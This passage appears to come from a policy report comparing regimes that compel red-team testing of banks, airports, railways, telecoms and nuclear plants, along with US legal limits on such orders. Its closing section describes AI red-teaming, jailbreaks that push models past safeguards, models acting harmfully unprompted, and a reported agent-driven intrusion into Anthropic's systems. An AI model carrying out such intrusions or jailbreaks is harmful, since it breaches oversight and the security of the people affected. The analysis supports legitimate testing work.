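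The compulsory tests are too recent to judge by their results. A bank notified in July 2025 would have finished only in late 2026 if it took as long as Lindeman did. DORA also doesn't require anyone to publish the results, so outsiders may never get a failure count like the one the NRC has given Congress.

### Who picks the attackers, and who sees the results

The largest banks must use only external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the regulator approves, but at least every third test must use external testers. A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal. The intelligence company must always be external.

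Hiring an external company only partly guarantees independence, because the bank chooses and pays it, and a red team that embarrasses its client might not be hired again. The bank also proposes the scope and picks the scenarios. But the authority must approve the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan, and its test managers receive updates at least weekly, which makes it harder to arrange a deliberately weak attack. In 2025 NEI supported a similar arrangement as a fallback for American nuclear plants. The shortage of qualified attackers could also weaken the tests, because in exceptional circumstances a bank may hire people who don't meet all the criteria, provided that it manages the added risk.

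DORA requires the firm to give the authority a summary of the findings, its repair plans and proof that it followed the rules. The plans must give a root cause, a proposed fix and the person or department responsible for every finding. Under the delegated regulation, test managers also receive the red and blue teams' reports, but they can ask for versions without sensitive information, which reduces the risk of someone stealing detailed instructions for breaking into Europe's largest banks.

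The ECB wants the tests to be a learning experience for the bank and an effective supervisory tool. These aims conflict somewhat, since a bank that expects its supervisors to use the findings against it has a reason to hide weaknesses. The Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during the test. Supervisors still get the results afterwards and follow up on the repairs. A bank that neglects those repairs risks serious consequences, but DORA doesn't make failing to stop the test attack a violation in itself.

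Banks run many of their systems on other companies' computers. According to Tuominen, spending on cloud services rose from around 4 percent of banks' IT budgets in 2021 to 17 percent in 2025. DORA requires banks to consider outsourced systems when they decide what to test, and to get any supplier in scope to take part. Article 30 requires them to write that cooperation into contracts for critical functions. If a simulated attack could harm the supplier's other customers, several banks can share one test, and the supplier may hire the testers itself under the direction of one of the banks.

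The EU also oversees critical technology suppliers directly. Its overseers can demand information and inspect suppliers, and a supplier that resists can face daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for six months. DORA's list of their powers doesn't include ordering a simulated attack, so a bank's contract is the main way to make a cloud company accept one.

### What a refusal costs

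DORA requires member states to set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties but leaves the amounts to them. *DORA Penalty Regimes* (November 2025), a survey by the law firm DLA Piper, found large differences between countries. The highest fine for a company was about €2 million in the Czech Republic, €5 million in Luxembourg, and €20 million or 10 percent of annual turnover, whichever was higher, in Italy. France had not yet set any fines. Germany's maximum was €5 million, which DLA Piper says applied to only two kinds of breach, including failure to carry out the test. Germany thus seems to treat refusing the test as one of the most serious breaches of DORA.

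Lindeman would have more to lose because the ECB supervises it. According to the ECB's *Sanctions* page, the ECB can fine a bank up to 10 percent of its annual turnover, or twice what it gained from the breach, for violating directly applicable EU law. If Lindeman's turnover were €4 billion, 10 percent would be €400 million. But the page does not mention DORA, and the underlying law, as reprinted by Better Regulation, covers only requirements for which EU law makes such penalties available to regulators. A bank could argue that DORA does not make them available because it only tells countries to create their own penalties.

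The ECB could get around that argument by formally ordering the bank to hold the test and then punishing it for disobeying. Slides from the ECB (2025) list fines and periodic penalty payments among its tools for this. Under a separate EU regulation on ECB sanctions, the periodic payments can reach 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day the bank disobeys, for up to six months. For Lindeman, that would be up to about €550,000 a day.

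An open refusal seems unlikely given those penalties. A bank is more likely to cooperate badly, for example by missing deadlines or failing to keep the test secret. The ECB's test managers first warn a bank that is starting to fall out of compliance. If that fails, the ECB can end the test and require another, or withhold the attestation. Starting again would be a substantial punishment for a bank that has already spent a year on the test. DORA also requires regulators to publish final penalties, usually with the firm's name, so a refusal could become public even though a test that was ended early would stay secret.

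### CBEST, which began without a statutory duty

The Bank of England launched a similar scheme, CBEST, in 2014, four years before TIBER-EU. A participating firm hires an accredited intelligence company and an accredited red team to attack its important live systems while the regulators supervise. No statute mentioned the scheme, and the first firms took part voluntarily.

In 2015 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, recommended that regulators work with the most important firms to ensure that they "complete CBEST tests and adopt individual cyber resilience action plans". The recommendation led supervisors to expect large banks to complete CBEST tests, but it put no legal duty on firms because it was addressed to the regulators.

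A bank that declined a test would still be subject to the rules of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Its Fundamental Rule 7 requires a firm to deal with regulators "in an open and co-operative way". That phrase does not mention attacks, and a bank could perhaps comply while explaining why it considered a test too risky. Newer rules require banks to test whether their important services could survive a "severe but plausible" disruption, but a bank can do that without hiring attackers.

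Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives regulators a firmer power to require a firm to provide a report by an outside specialist, or to appoint the specialist themselves. A report on a bank's cyber defences could presumably involve attacking them, though the section doesn't require the bank to accept an attack on its live systems. These powers probably matter more as threats than as legal tools, because a bank, like the American nuclear plants of the 1990s, has little to gain from fighting its regulator over a test.

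The Bank publishes summaries of test findings, which describe recurring weaknesses such as poor passwords, badly configured systems and staff who fall for deceptive messages. The summaries don't identify firms, so readers can't tell from them whether a particular bank improved. The regulators do punish technology failures. In December 2022 they fined TSB, a British bank, £48.65 million over a botched move to a new computer system in 2018. That case concerned ordinary preparation and testing, not CBEST.

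### American exchanges and clearing houses

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, wrote its testing duty into regulations in 2016. Section 38.1051 covers exchanges, and section 39.18 covers clearing houses, which guarantee trades. The CFTC's *System Safeguards Testing Requirements for Derivatives Clearing Organizations* (2016) gives 19 September 2016 as the date section 39.18 took effect.

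Both rules require external penetration testing. For clearing houses, this means trying to get into their automated systems from outside "to identify and exploit vulnerabilities", according to the definition reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 39.18*. The definition doesn't require secrecy or imitation of a particular attacker, so a clearing house could comply with a much narrower exercise than Lindeman's.

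The rules are stricter about who does the testing. The CFTC (2016) set minimum test frequencies for the larger exchanges. A "covered" exchange, one with at least 5 percent of the trading volume on US derivatives exchanges, "shall engage independent contractors" for an external penetration test every year. Clearing houses of any size have the same duty. Exchanges and clearing houses may use their own employees for additional tests, but not employees who build or run the systems being tested.

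The CFTC's rules require tests broad enough to find weaknesses that would let an intruder disrupt operations or tamper with data, but leave the details to the company. The board and senior managers must review the results, and the CFTC can ask to see the reports. For each weakness, the company decides whether to fix it or accept the risk, and must document its reasons. DORA calls for a proposed remedy for every finding, so the CFTC's rules are considerably more lenient at this stage, though they require external tests three times as often.

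If a company skips a test, the CFTC can sue it in court or bring its own enforcement case. In September 2019 the Options Clearing Corporation, a large clearing house, agreed to pay $20 million to the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly over weaknesses in its information security. The case shows that the CFTC will enforce its rules on computer systems even against a company the markets depend on heavily, though it did not involve a refused penetration test.

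### "Any inspections or tests" at American airports

US airports and airlines must let the government test them directly. Section 1542.5 of the federal transport security regulations requires an airport operator to allow the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), "at any time or place, to make any inspections or tests" to determine compliance. Section 1544.3 uses the same words for airlines. Inspectors may also enter secured areas without an airport-issued badge, so they can walk through a door that should have been locked and see whether any employee challenges them.

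The word "tests" gives officials a firmer basis for staging an attack than an ordinary power to inspect. A federal statute, section 44916 of title 49, supports this power by allowing "anonymous tests" of security systems at airports and airlines. The power is limited, however, because the purpose of a test under the two regulations is to determine compliance. The TSA could test whether an airport controls its doors as its security programme requires, but it would have more difficulty justifying a mock assault by gunmen whom the airport has no duty to stop.

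That link to compliance also makes a failed test more consequential. If an airport's programme requires employees to challenge strangers and an employee ignores one without a badge, the test is direct evidence of a violation. The NRC, by contrast, spent the 1990s arguing over whether losing a mock attack was evidence of a violation. The TSA can impose civil penalties. For an airline, the basic statutory maximum is $25,000 per violation before adjustments for inflation.

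The published test results are bad, though many are old. Between late 1998 and early 1999, testers from the Transportation Department's inspector general got into secure areas at eight large airports in 117 of 173 attempts. Airlines ran the passenger checkpoints then, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested them by trying to carry weapons through. The FAA could fine an airline whose screeners failed. Congress's auditors reported that screeners had missed 13 percent of dangerous objects in 1978 and 20 percent in 1987.

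Clear authority didn't ensure that the FAA acted on what it found. Bogdan Dzakovic, who led attacks for its red team, complained after September 2001 that managers had ignored years of poor results. In 2003 the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints from federal employees, announced that an investigation had confirmed gross mismanagement of the red team programme.

The best-known result since then came in 2015, when the press reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got banned items past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. We can learn little about private operators from it, because by then the screeners at nearly all American airports worked for the TSA, so one part of the government was testing another. The department responded by reassigning the TSA's acting head, which it couldn't do in quite the same way to the head of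 an airport operator.

### Ofcom's power to specify the attack

British telecoms companies have a standing duty to test their networks, and their regulator can order particular tests. Parliament added these powers to the Communications Act 2003 through the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. Regulation 14 of the 2022 security regulations requires all but the smallest companies to test their networks at appropriate intervals. These companies must simulate a real attacker's techniques as far as possible, and take reasonable steps to prevent the defenders from anticipating the test or learning how it will work.

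Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, can send a company an assessment notice under section 105O of the Act. The notice can require the company to "carry out specified tests" or arrange for "another person" to do so. Ofcom can therefore demand an outside tester and choose what the tester attempts. It can also send people to the company's premises to watch. The company must pay the reasonable costs of Ofcom's assessment.

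Section 105O allows a test that risks damage or a real security breach only if it uses the kind of techniques expected from "a person seeking to cause a security compromise". Parliament evidently expected some of these tests to be dangerous, and the section gives an unusually direct legal basis for attacking a private company's live network.

A company can appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal against a notice, and usually doesn't have to comply until the deadline for appealing has passed. If it refuses after that, it could be fined up to 10 percent of its relevant turnover, or £100,000 a day while the refusal continues. Ofcom also runs TBEST, a voluntary scheme modelled on CBEST, but a company invited to join presumably knows that Ofcom could order a similar test anyway. Ofcom does not appear to have publicly fined any company for refusing a test.

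### Australia's fallback when an operator won't test

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 gives the government a power over "systems of national significance" that the other regimes lack. These are especially important assets in sectors including energy, telecoms, transport and finance. The government had declared 168 of them by 2023 but keeps their identities secret, so the public can't learn how a particular one performed.

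Under section 30CM, the secretary of the responsible department can order the operator to "undertake a cyber security exercise". The operator plans the exercise, but the secretary may send officials to watch. The operator must then give the secretary an evaluation report. If that report is inadequate, the secretary can require one from an external auditor. Section 30CU lets the secretary order the operator to carry out a vulnerability assessment or have someone else do it.

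Neither order necessarily requires a simulated attack. The exercise has to test how well the operator would prepare for and respond to an incident, which managers could do by discussing a written scenario. An operator told only to hold an "exercise" could reasonably choose that option. A vulnerability assessment can include a penetration test, but it can also be a review of the system's design or a scan for known flaws. The government would need to specify an adversarial test in the notice, and a court might then have to decide whether the Act allows the notice to be that specific.

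The maximum fine for disobeying either order is small enough that a large electricity network might well prefer paying it to risking an outage. It is 200 penalty units, which at the value set in November 2024 was A$66,000, or A$330,000 for a company. But under section 30CW, if an operator doesn't or can't carry out a vulnerability assessment, the secretary can send officials to do it, and the operator must give them access and reasonable help. An operator that refuses can therefore still be tested, and loses its choice of tester.

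### The four questions, regime by regime

Only the airport and airline rules clearly use government employees as the attackers. The other regimes mostly rely on operators to hire or supply the attackers, which costs the regulator less and lets it avoid responsibility if a test breaks a live system.

| Regime | Must the operator test? | Must it admit outside testers? | Who designs the attack? | What follows from failure? |
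|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: DORA | Yes, if designated, normally every three years | Always for the largest banks, and at least every third test for others | The firm and its contractors, with the authority's approval | A repair plan that supervisors follow up |
| UK: CBEST | No explicit duty, but strong pressure from supervisors | Yes, for a test to count as CBEST | The firm and its contractors, under the regulators' supervision | A repair plan that supervisors follow up |
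| US: CFTC rules | Yes, at least yearly for clearing houses and the larger exchanges | Yes, for the required annual external test | The company, within a scope set by the rules | The company fixes the weakness or documents why it accepts the risk |
| US: airport and airline rules | It must allow tests whenever the TSA chooses | Yes, TSA staff | The TSA | Possible civil penalties if the test reveals a violation |
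| UK: Ofcom's powers | Yes, at appropriate intervals, and when Ofcom orders a test | Only if Ofcom's notice requires it | The company, unless Ofcom specifies the test | Possible enforcement if the test reveals a breach of security duties |
| Australia: critical infrastructure powers | Only when ordered, and the order may not require an attack | Not normally, but officials can take over a vulnerability assessment | Mostly the operator, within the terms of the notice | A report to the government after an exercise or assessment, with no automatic penalty |

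## What limits does US law put on compelled testing?

No American court appears to have ruled on whether a regulator may order a mock attack on a private company. Operators have rarely refused one, so the limits have to be inferred from cases in other areas, namely fishing boats, plumbing firms, pesticides and horse racing.

The limits depend a lot on whether the regulator requires the operator to attack its own defences, directly or through a contractor, or to admit attackers who act for the government. A requirement to admit government attackers is much easier to challenge, mainly because the Constitution restricts government searches.

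### Has Congress given the agency this power?

A federal agency can demand only what a statute allows. For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its authority.

In the dispute behind that ruling, as ELR's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) summarises it, fishing companies argued that a federal agency could not make them pay for the observers that a fishery plan required. The Supreme Court didn't settle who had to pay and sent that question back to the lower courts. An operator billed for a compulsory red team could make a similar argument, because a power to send in a tester does not obviously include a power to charge the operator for one.

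Where Congress has expressly left a matter to an agency's judgment, as section 170D does with the classes of nuclear facility to test, a court mostly checks that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned sensibly. Judges may also give weight to an interpretation that an agency has held consistently for decades. A regulator that newly interpreted an old inspection statute as allowing it to stage attacks would get neither benefit.

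The major questions doctrine requires clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from using an air pollution law to shift electricity generation away from coal.

The scope of the major questions doctrine is still unsettled. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs by six votes to three. The majority held that a power to "regulate" importation did not include a power to impose tariffs (Venable, *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine*, 2026), but only three justices relied on the doctrine (King, Farah and Clark, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*, 2026). Chief Justice John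 Roberts rejected the argument that the doctrine does not apply to emergency powers and, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), urged courts to be sceptical of claimed emergencies. A security regulator therefore can't count on avoiding the doctrine by invoking an emergency.

Most testing programmes are probably too small to trigger the major questions doctrine. Mock attacks on a few dozen nuclear plants, or penetration tests at large clearing houses, cost very little compared with tariffs on most of the country's imports. A regulator would be more likely to trigger the doctrine if it relied on a general inspection power to order mock attacks across a whole sector of the economy. For a smaller programme, the ordinary meaning of the statute is likely to matter more than the doctrine.

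### The EPA's attempt to stretch an old rule

American states regularly audit their public water systems in what are called sanitary surveys. EPA rules had long required these surveys to cover a system's equipment and operation. In a memorandum on 3 March 2023, the EPA stated that the same rules already required states to evaluate the cybersecurity of operational technology, the computers that control pumps, valves and treatment. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the EPA cited the Safe Drinking Water Act as its authority, and utilities would have had to fix any weaknesses found in the surveys.

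*Legal Petition for Review Filed by Three State Attorney Generals* (2023), from ASDWA, the association of state drinking water regulators, reports that Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa petitioned the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on 17 April. Iowa's attorney general complained about the cost to small towns. According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, the states' main legal argument was that the memorandum was really a new rule, which the EPA had issued without the legally required public notice.

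Two associations of water utilities joined the states and asked the court to suspend the memorandum. They also worried that the EPA's approach could create new cybersecurity problems. The court granted their request on 12 July, according to ASDWA's *EPA's Cybersecurity Approach on Pause Following Court Order* (2023). The EPA withdrew the memorandum in October, and ASDWA's *EPA Withdraws Memorandum Requiring Cybersecurity Assessments in Sanitary Surveys* (2023) attributes the withdrawal to the litigation.

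The court never decided whether the EPA was right, but judges consider who is likely to win before they suspend a government measure, so the order was a bad sign for the agency. The EPA's reading of its rules had some merit. A computer that runs a pump is plausibly part of a water system's equipment, and an inspector might reasonably ask who else can switch the pump off. The agency was weaker on procedure, because states and utilities had no chance to comment on what they saw as a new duty.

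An agency that read "inspect" to include "attack" would be going much further than the EPA did, since the memorandum only required someone to assess a system's security. Proposing a regulation and taking comments would fix the procedural problem, but the agency would still need a statute broad enough to support the regulation.

### The railways' challenge to the TSA

Railways fared worse than the water utilities when they challenged a cybersecurity programme. The security directives that the TSA has issued to important railways since October 2022 come close to compelling an adversarial test. *Security Directive 1580/82-2022-01C* (2024) requires a railway to write a plan for assessing its own defences and get the TSA's approval. The plan must include ways of finding weaknesses "such as penetration testing", including tests by red teams and "purple" teams, in which attackers and defenders work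 together. The railway must assess at least a third of its security measures each year and all of them every three years, and report the results to the TSA annually.

The directive lets the railway choose the tester and design the attack. The words "such as" may let a railway propose a plan without a red team, though the TSA could refuse to approve it. The directive requires railways to show the TSA their records, including firewall rules and up to 24 hours of captured network traffic, but it doesn't provide for TSA staff to attack the network themselves.

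Two American subsidiaries of the Canadian railway CN challenged three versions of the directive in the Seventh Circuit. The TSA had issued all three without inviting public comment, under an emergency procedure in its statute. Two railway associations supported CN, arguing that the agency had not shown an emergency that justified renewing the directive for years, according to Railway Age's *ASLRRA, AAR File Amicus Brief in Support of Railroads Suit Against TSA*. Nine states also supported CN in the South Carolina Attorney General's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024).

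On 21 August 2025 the court rejected all of CN's arguments (*Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration*, FindLaw). The judges conceded that CN's view of the emergency had "intuitive appeal", but the statute directs the TSA to skip public comment whenever its head "determines" that a directive must be issued immediately to protect transport security. The judges also pointed out that American emergencies often last for years. One concerning Iran dates from 1979. They dismissed CN's complaint that the TSA had not weighed costs against benefits, because the relevant clause covers a "regulation" but not a "security directive".

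CN's argument about authority matters more for testing. CN claimed that the statute required the TSA to do certain things itself but gave it no power to regulate railways. The court disagreed, relying on the TSA's responsibility for security in all forms of transport together with its powers to make regulations, oversee security measures at transport facilities, and "inspect, maintain, and test security facilities, equipment, and systems".

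This decision is the closest an American court has come to approving a compulsory testing programme, but CN's reported arguments did not single out the red-team clause, and the court did not discuss it. The decision gives even less support to simulated attacks by the TSA itself. The statute uses the word "test" alongside "maintain", and the TSA would be unlikely to maintain a private railway's firewalls, so Congress may have been thinking of the TSA's own equipment, such as airport scanners.

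The reasoning may also be vulnerable. The judges relied on older cases that required substantial deference to the TSA, and they didn't mention *Loper Bright*. Some of the long emergencies they cited arose under the same law that the Supreme Court read narrowly in the tariff case six months later. CN would still struggle to use that ruling, because the TSA's statute sets out an emergency procedure, whereas the law in the tariff case did not mention tariffs.

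Even if the decision stands, an emergency directive is a fragile basis for a testing programme. A directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of officials from several departments ratifies it, and even then the TSA has had to renew it every year. The Seventh Circuit wrote that directives were probably the wrong tool for a permanent programme. In November 2024 the TSA proposed an ordinary regulation, which it estimated would cost freight railways about $100 million a year. It had not finalized the regulation when the court ruled.

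### When is a test a search?

A government team that climbs a company's fence or breaks into its servers is almost certainly conducting a search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes.

The basic rule for inspectors comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). In September 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the employees' work area. Nobody had complained about the company, which had turned up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether the inspector had a warrant and, when he didn't, refused to let him in. The Court sided with Barlow, although the statute authorised inspections without a warrant.

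The warrant the Court had in mind is easy to get. The agency only has to show a judge that it picked the company under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how often businesses of that type should be inspected. It doesn't need evidence that the company has broken the law, and it can apply without telling the company, which preserves surprise. A nuclear-style schedule of one test every three years would probably meet the neutral-criteria standard easily.

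The Court made an exception for "closely regulated" industries, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) explains how it works. Five police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of the cars and parts he had bought. He had neither. They copied down the identification numbers of vehicles in the yard, found that some were stolen, and arrested him. The Court upheld the search although the officers had no warrant, because someone who enters a closely regulated business knows that inspections come with it. It set three conditions:

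1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The inspection programme must be regular and certain enough to replace a warrant. Owners must know that inspections will happen and what they cover, and the law must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

It is less clear what makes an industry closely regulated. The U.S. Supreme Court has looked at how long the government has supervised an industry, how pervasive the rules are, and whether an owner "cannot help but be aware" of periodic inspections. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it also emphasised danger. Los Angeles required hoteliers to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand or face up to six months in jail. The city argued that hotels were closely regulated, but the Court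 replied that it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years (liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards) and that running a hotel posed no comparable risk to the public. Rules on licences, taxes and clean linen weren't enough, since most businesses must follow similar rules.

Nuclear power isn't on the list of four, but it would very likely qualify. A footnote in *Burger* quotes an earlier mining case in which the Court thought it would be absurd if new industries with enormous potential dangers, "such as the nuclear power industry", could never face warrantless searches. The argument for including banks and airports is also strong, because the government supervises them so heavily. The argument would be weaker for a new industry with few rules of its own, however dangerous, because its owners would have had less reason to expect inspections.

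Even in a closely regulated industry, a mock attack might fail the other conditions. The NRC would struggle to argue that a warrant would ruin the surprise, because it already tells plants when to expect the attack. It has a better case on the third condition, because it tests on a three-year schedule and the design basis threat limits the attackers. The TSA's power to test airports "at any time or place" is much less constrained. The NRC and the TSA may never need to win these arguments, because licensees and airports normally consent.

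Under *Patel*, an operator outside the closely regulated industries that objects to a test must have a chance to argue its case before a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty. For an announced test, this would mean a hearing and some delay. A covert test is harder to fit to this rule because an operator can't contest an order it doesn't know about. The regulator could get a warrant in secret, but a judge would want to know which statute authorised the attack and where the attackers would stop. Because red teams prefer to choose their next step based on what they find, the regulator would have to fix the permitted systems and methods in advance, much as European authorities do when they approve a bank's test.

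State law can be stricter than federal law. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court refused to follow *Burger* under the state's own constitution, so a New York state regulator could not safely rely on the closely regulated exception.

The Fourth Amendment is much less relevant to tests that the operator runs itself. It applies to private parties only when they act for the government, but they can count as doing so when the government compels them to act. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests that railways gave their workers under federal rules as government searches, but upheld them. The railways, however, were testing other people's bodies. A company that hires a red team to break into its own network has consented to the intrusion, even if reluctantly, in a way that those workers had not.

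No court has applied these rules to an adversarial test, so the following table is a best guess:

| What the regulator demands | Is it a government search? | What the regulator probably needs |
|---|---|---|
| The operator tests itself and keeps the results | Probably not | A statute or regulation that requires the test |
| The operator tests itself and hands over the results | The demand for records may be | A chance for the operator to object before any penalty |
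| The operator admits a tester who acts for the regulator | Almost certainly | Consent, a warrant, or a closely regulated industry that meets the three conditions |
| The regulator probes only what any member of the public can reach | Probably not | Legal authority to run the test, but no warrant |

The last row follows from *Barlow's*, where the Court said that an inspector needs no warrant to observe what the public can observe. A government tester could therefore stand in a bank's lobby or read its website without a warrant. The rule would not cover guessing a customer's password, because the public has no right to enter that account.

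### Secrets and rights of entry

A thorough test produces information that an operator would want to keep secret, such as a network diagram or a list of ways to break in. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and trade secrets can count as property.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the EPA health and safety data that had cost it more than $23 million to develop. In 1978 Congress changed the law so that the EPA could disclose some of this data and use it to evaluate competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that whether this was a taking of Monsanto's property depended on when the company had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law had promised to protect data that a company marked as trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking. After the 1978 change, Monsanto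 knew that the EPA might disclose its data and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell its products, so there was no taking.

The regulator should therefore state at the start of a testing programme who will see the results, and keep to it. The TSA directive, for example, treats the plans and results that railways submit as sensitive information and restricts them to people who need to know, though it also allows the TSA to share them with other agencies. If the TSA published one railway's results, the railway could point to those assurances, as Monsanto did. The TSA might reply that a security flaw isn't a trade secret, because keeping it secret protects the company from criminals, not competitors. That reply would be less convincing if the TSA published a proprietary system design that a tester had copied.

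A successful takings claim would usually bring compensation but would not stop the test. In *Monsanto*, the Court refused to block the disclosures because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. A duty to test also creates less exposure than a duty to admit outsiders, because the operator can keep the raw findings and send the regulator a summary.

The law limits what the government can demand in return for permission to do business. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government could not take part of farmers' raisin crops without paying, as a condition of letting them sell raisins. The Court reasoned that a permit to sell dangerous pesticides is a valuable government benefit, but that being allowed to sell raisins is not. A nuclear operating licence is much closer to the pesticide permit. A company in an industry that needs no licence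 would have a better argument that it received no benefit in return for what the government demanded.

Physical entry alone can be a taking. California let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, and in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) the Supreme Court held that the state had to pay for that access. The Court added that reasonable health and safety inspections required as a condition of a licence or permit would generally not be takings. A mock attack on a reactor fits that exception fairly well, since the government licenses reactors largely because of the harm an attack or accident could cause.

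### Giving private testers public power

American law lets regulators rely on private attackers, but it limits how much the government can let private people decide.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set hours and wages for everyone else. It objected especially to giving companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court applied the same idea in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it upheld an arrangement in which a private non-profit organisation calculates how much a federal phone and internet subsidy fund needs. It did so because the organisation only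 advises the Federal Communications Commission, which makes the decision.

The NRC's traditional mock attacks look safe by this standard because its inspectors kept control of the scenarios and the results. Wackenhut's position in 2004 would have been more troubling if its attackers could also have failed plants that its competitors guarded. A scheme would face real legal risk if a private tester could choose which companies to attack, declare that they had failed, and trigger a penalty that no official reviewed.

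Courts have not settled how much official review is enough. Congress created a private authority, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to police safety and doping in horse racing. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the authority had too much enforcement power because it could investigate, search and punish before the FTC had any say. Two other appeals courts had upheld the same law. In 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth Circuit's decision and told that court to reconsider the case in light of *Consumers' Research*. A regulator that wanted to limit its legal risk would approve each attack in advance, as the ECB does, rather than wait to hear an appeal.

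These cases matter less when a company hires its own red team, because a team that reports to the company works under a contract and has no government authority over it.

### How definite must the order be?

An agency with the authority to order better security must still tell the company what to do clearly enough for a court to determine whether the company obeyed. The FTC learned this in its case against LabMD, a medical testing laboratory.

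A billing manager at LabMD accidentally shared files containing patients' names, birth dates, social security numbers and laboratory test codes, according to WBK's *Eleventh Circuit Invalidates FTC Cease and Desist Order Requiring "Reasonable" Cybersecurity Measures*. Tiversa, a security company that nobody had asked to test LabMD, found one of the files through a file-sharing program and offered to sell LabMD its help. LabMD declined, and Tiversa later arranged for the file to reach the FTC.

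An FTC judge dismissed the case, but the commissioners reversed that decision in 2016. They ordered LabMD to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information (Mondaq, *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable*). The Eleventh Circuit threw out the order in June 2018. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness had broken the law, but they found that the order held the company to an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness". Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) quotes their complaint that the order included "precious little" about how to carry out the overhaul it required.

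The problem was partly practical. If the FTC had later accused LabMD of disobeying its order, a judge would have had to hear experts from both sides and decide whether a reasonable security programme would include each missing safeguard, with heavy penalties at stake.

It is fairly easy to write a testing order that is specific enough for a court to enforce. For example, a regulator could order an operator to hire an independent company to attack its payment system by 1 June, using specified methods, and to send the regulator the report. A court could check whether the operator had done so. The FTC's Safeguards Rule, which covers lenders and other financial companies that aren't banks, now requires a penetration test every year unless the company monitors its systems continuously. That requirement is clear, although companies could still dispute how good the test must be.

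An order to pass a test is harder to write. "Be able to defeat a competent attacker" would be as vague as the order against LabMD, because a sufficiently good attacker can beat almost anyone. The NRC defines the attacker in its design basis threat, but that didn't prevent the long dispute over exercises that defenders lost. *LabMD* binds only the federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and it concerned an order under one FTC statute, so an agency with a more specific law might be allowed a looser standard. The agency could also order the test first, then use the findings to write a second order that names the door or server the operator has to fix.

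## What would an outside attack on an AI system test, and against what standard?

"AI red-teaming" can mean attacking the company that builds a model or trying to make the model misbehave. A tester who attacks the company tries to reach its internal systems, code or model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model). Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's permission. A tester who examines the model's behavior usually has access to it already. They try to get it to give dangerous help, or give it a task and watch whether it does something harmful that nobody asked for.

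Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its infrastructure and code under the bug bounty rules it published on 7 May 2026. The rules exclude jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, and require researchers to report them to a different address. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) likewise lists information security separately from model misuse and unintended model behaviour.

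An attack on the company is the closer match for a mock attack on a nuclear plant, because in both cases attackers try to reach something valuable that defenders are guarding. The best nuclear comparison is probably with the factories that hold highly enriched uranium, where theft is a central worry. But a company may not notice that its weights have been copied, because it still has the original, whereas stolen uranium is missing from the inventory.

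Testing a model for misuse somewhat resembles an NRC mock attack on a nuclear plant, with the model's safeguards corresponding to the plant's guards. The comparison fails when the test is of what the model might do on its own, because the model then corresponds to the possible attacker rather than the plant.

### Cathedral's attack on Anthropic

In early October 2026, according to the business news site Inc. Russia, a security startup called Cathedral told Anthropic that it had entered some of the company's internal systems. Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. Cathedral said its AI agents had exploited weaknesses in business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and internal chat messages in less than 12 hours (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked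 Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, citing the Washington Post).

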